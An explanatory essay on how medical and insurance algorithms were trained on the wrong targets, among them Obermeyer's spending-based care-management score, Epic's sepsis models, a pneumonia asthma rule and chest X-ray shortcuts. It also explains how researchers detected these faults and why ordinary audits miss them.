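People who appeal an insurer's denial often win. According to the health policy organisation KFF, private insurers providing Medicare benefits through Medicare Advantage wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those. These roughly 306,000 reversals were fewer than one in ten of all denials. KFF also found that customers on the federal insurance marketplace appealed less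 than 1% of refused claims that year, and that insurers reversed 44% of the refusals appealed.

The people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the share of all Medicare Advantage denials that were mistakes is probably lower than four fifths. The figures also combine decisions that involved algorithms with decisions that didn't. But a reversal rate this high is a reason to examine a sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

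Families who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing home care. The program uses earlier patients' records to estimate how long a patient will need such care. The families allege that more than 90% of its denials were wrong, a figure based on the few that people appealed. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides care and does not decide coverage. If the program learned from how long earlier patients stayed, it could have the wrong target, because some of them may have left when their money or coverage ran out. An appeal can restore one patient's care without revealing this problem.

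Medicare's own AI trial, WISeR, has produced a more useful kind of record. It uses AI from six vendors to help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records by suing, and Nonalgorithmic summarises them. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%.

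The AI was not necessarily wrong 58% of the time when it withheld approval, because its designers may have wanted it to pass every doubtful case to a person. This is worth checking because part of the vendors' pay comes from the savings on care that Medicare doesn't cover. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. It did not announce these demands, and Nonalgorithmic does not report that any vendor changed its model as a result.

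## How were wrong targets in medical algorithms found?

Researchers have traced the failures of several medical models to the targets the models were trained to predict. In the four best-documented cases, they published enough detail to show how they found the fault.

| Model | What it learned to predict | What mattered | How people found the gap | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care management score | Medical spending | Health need | Researchers compared how ill patients with equal scores were | The maker tested a new label |
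| Epic's first sepsis model | Sepsis that doctors had recognised and billed for | Sepsis that doctors had not yet noticed | Hospital researchers tested it against clinical criteria | Epic released a new model, but many hospitals kept the old one |
| Pneumonia risk models | Death under the usual care | Death if sent home | Researchers and doctors read a model's rules | The project rejected its most accurate models |
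| Chest X-ray models | Disease labels that varied with the source of the image | Signs of disease in the lungs | Researchers tested images from other hospitals, then used explanations | These were research models, so there was no product to correct |

The table can't show how often each method works, because nobody can list the wrong targets that nobody has found.

### Spending in place of health need

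Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex conditions extra nursing and appointments. The health systems often use commercial software to choose the patients, and by industry estimates such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients.

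The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medication and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic conditions and compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

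The gap arose because the algorithm was trained to predict spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients, probably because they faced more barriers to care and had less reason to trust the health system. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will therefore score them lower than equally ill white patients.

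### Two audits that would have passed the algorithm

Validating the algorithm's performance against spending would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Black patients with a median score later cost $5,147 on average, compared with $4,995 for white patients with the same score. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Black patients in the sample were sicker on average than white patients, so selection by health need would have included even more of them than the algorithm did. A disparity test of who was selected would therefore have been misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those automatically identified for the programme, which implies that the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. This gives white patients an impact ratio of about 0.63, so an auditor who applied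 the four-fifths rule might have concluded that the algorithm was unfair to them.

The researchers found the fault because they measured health separately from spending. They also had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, and to the patients' later medical records.

People in the industry knew the algorithm's objective. A Society of Actuaries review of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, had judged them by how well they predicted costs. Stating a model's target plainly is therefore not always enough, since experts can read it and see nothing wrong. Actuaries specialize in costs, though, and a committee of doctors might have reacted differently.

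Doctors who reviewed individual patients did little to correct the algorithm, even though they saw extra information in each patient's records. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Enrolling patients at random from each band of scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole shortfall.

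### What a new label changed

The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this with a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two were equally ill. The simulation measures the size of the gap, and no algorithm in the study achieved the 46.5% share.

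In a more practical test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same inputs, each with a different label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
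| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total spending nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected. The new group accounted for less of the spending, but that is a loss only if the hospital's goal is to find expensive patients.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It can miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor, and the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones extra nursing would help most.

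The algorithm's maker confirmed the problem by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The study describes plans to build an improved label into a later version of the algorithm but does not report that any hospital received that version.

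Newer methods may make such faults easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, presents a tool called AEquity that compares possible labels for signs of bias. In a test on the health-cost problem, data from 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased of three labels, although people still had to supply the alternatives to spending.

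### Sepsis that doctors had already noticed

Epic, the medical records company, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model updates each patient's risk several times an hour so that staff can start treatment early. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if hospitals had billed them for it, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, although its purpose was to help them recognise it sooner.

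Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. It used a definition of sepsis closer to the one federal agencies use, and found an AUC of 0.63.

The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and caught 33% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, whereas alerts for a random 18% of stays would have caught about 18%. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The model caught 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

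Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers had skipped the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model, and that other studies had reached different results. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under Epic's definition of sepsis. Both AUCs could be correct, since they measured how well the model predicted different things.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how much the model's performance depended on doctors already suspecting sepsis. They recalculated its performance using progressively earlier predictions from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan.

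| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first related test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all patients had sepsis, so by the last row an alert carried no information. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. A model that uses those orders as inputs can look accurate by repeating what doctors already suspect, a problem known as label leakage. Some of the decline may instead occur because any model has less information early in a stay.

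A list of the model's inputs could have raised the same concern, because it included antibiotics, but it would not have shown how much less accurate the model was without the doctors' help.

Results elsewhere varied. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had several illnesses.

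### Did Epic's new model fix the target?

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that work began in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan validation appeared, so that study can't have prompted the project. The new model uses a different label, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of both infection and organ failure. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients' data.

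*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on about 227,000 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model at the same sites. The new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis, so it does much more than copy doctors. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts are still false.

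The new label still depends partly on what doctors do. Researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to medical records count an infection only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as free of it in both training and validation. Alerts could also make the model look more accurate than it is by prompting doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new model went into use, which makes the second problem less worrying.

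Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing staff its scores. They tested it against three standard definitions of sepsis. The share of the same patient visits counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9% depending on the definition, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A vendor or hospital could therefore improve the reported result considerably just by choosing a different definition.

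A model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count its predictions. Most sepsis studies take each patient's highest score, which tests whether the model ever raised an alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 by this method at Tufts Medicine, another Boston health system. The AUC fell to 0.62 when the researchers tested whether each hour's score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Hourly results are closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift. Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients, which may partly explain why the model did worse on this measure than the four systems in Wong and colleagues' study.

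None of these studies measured whether the new model saved lives. A model can predict sepsis correctly and still make no difference if staff ignore the alert or would have started treatment anyway.

### The asthma rule, twenty years later

In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, researchers discovered the neural network's fault only because a readable model had learned the same fault. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the team then rejected its neural networks, although they were its most accurate models. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

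The team knew several ways to correct the asthma error in a neural network, but it was more worried about errors it couldn't see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment and do well, and the network could then have learned to send them home. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but with a weight that anyone could find and change.

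Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a newer kind of readable model and records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Their model calculates the log odds of death as

β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ),

where β₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each *f*ᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. A doctor can look at every curve on a chart. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843 and a hard-to-read method called random forests at 0.846. In this case, readability cost nothing in accuracy.

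The charts showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got help sooner. In the 2017 AAAS talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the old neural network had probably learned similar errors about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed in the 1990s because the rule-based system had no rules about those conditions. Reading one model is therefore an unreliable way to find out what another has learned.

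Editing a readable model is easier than choosing the right correction. Suppose the baseline risk of death is 10% and the model subtracts 0.5 from the log odds for asthma, which lowers the predicted risk to about 6%. An expert could delete the term, which would restore the prediction to 10%, or change it to +0.5, which would raise it to about 15%. The expert can't tell from the training data which is right, because the data include few if any patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment.

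Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) notes in a set of slides that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, because patients with asthma do die less often under the care they receive. The model needs repair only if a hospital uses it to decide on treatment.

### Could outcome data have revealed the asthma error?

Data on deaths alone could not have revealed the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they go straight to intensive care, and that 25% would die if sent home. A model trained on hospital records predicts a 5% death rate. An auditor who checks new patients at the same hospitals also finds 5%, so the prediction looks accurate.

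Checking deaths separately for patients with asthma would not reveal the problem either, because the model predicts deaths accurately in that group too. This is a form of the selective labels problem, since the hospital sees patients' outcomes only under the treatment it chose.

An auditor could have used treatment records to find the error, by adapting Obermeyer and colleagues' method to compare how much care patients with the same predicted risk of death received. Patients with asthma would have stood out, because many of them had gone to intensive care despite a low predicted risk. The dataset had only 46 features, so a computer could have repeated the comparison for each one, and nobody would have needed to suspect asthma in advance.

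Nobody seems to have tried this comparison on the pneumonia data, and it would probably produce some false leads. For example, doctors may treat a group intensively out of habit, in which case its low predicted risk could be accurate. Someone with medical knowledge would still have to interpret the results, as they did with the rule. The comparison also wouldn't show how many patients with asthma would die if sent home. Estimating that without a dangerous trial would require data from hospitals that treated such patients differently.

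Using the readable model took less time and money, and didn't require data on a second outcome. But a readable version of Obermeyer's algorithm probably wouldn't have contained a rule as strange as the one about asthma.

### Hospital marks on chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A network could therefore do well by identifying an image's source, and one trained to do so was correct more than 99.9% of the time.

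The pneumonia model had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.82 on images from Indiana University. To check the cause, the researchers created training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one source as at the other, the model's results improved on images from the familiar hospitals but not on Indiana's, as one would expect if the model were using an image's source to predict pneumonia.

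Models for detecting COVID-19 had a similar fault. DeGrave and others report in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that their models lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems. Models trained on a dataset from a single region did just as badly elsewhere, though the researchers had expected such a dataset to be safer.

A drop in performance at new hospitals doesn't identify the cause, since those hospitals might have had harder cases. DeGrave and others therefore used saliency maps and a second network that altered images until the model changed its answer. Both methods pointed to features outside the lungs, such as the text markers that technicians add to an X-ray. The explanations were useful because the researchers already knew that the model had failed and were looking for the reason, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour's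 trial had heat maps but hadn't been warned of a failure.

Outside testing exposed these shortcuts because the marks differed between hospitals. But if every hospital spends less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, a model that predicts spending will perform consistently everywhere, and outside testing won't show that it has the wrong target.

### How many models in use does anyone check?

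Local checks matter because the same model can perform very differently in different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's new model, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

Small hospitals may struggle to do such checks. A hospital with 1,000 admissions and a sepsis rate of 3% has only 30 cases on which to test the model. If the model catches 18 of them (60%), its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 42% and 78%.

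Hospitals in Nong and colleagues' 2023 survey could report a local accuracy check even if the check used the vendor's own label, so probably fewer would have caught a wrong target than the survey suggests. Published criticism also spreads slowly. According to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan validation, while 95 were using the new one.

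There seems to be no public count of how many FDA-authorised AI devices have been validated after sale. Evidence from before sale is patchy too. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 that 226 of 521 authorised devices (43%) had no published clinical validation data.

The FDA requires device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. This system is poorly suited to finding a wrong target, because there is no malfunction to report when an algorithm passes over a patient for extra nursing. The agency can order follow-up studies of some devices, and in September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. EU law goes further and requires manufacturers to collect performance data throughout a device's life, but manufacturers write their own monitoring plans, so a wrong target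 could still go unchecked.
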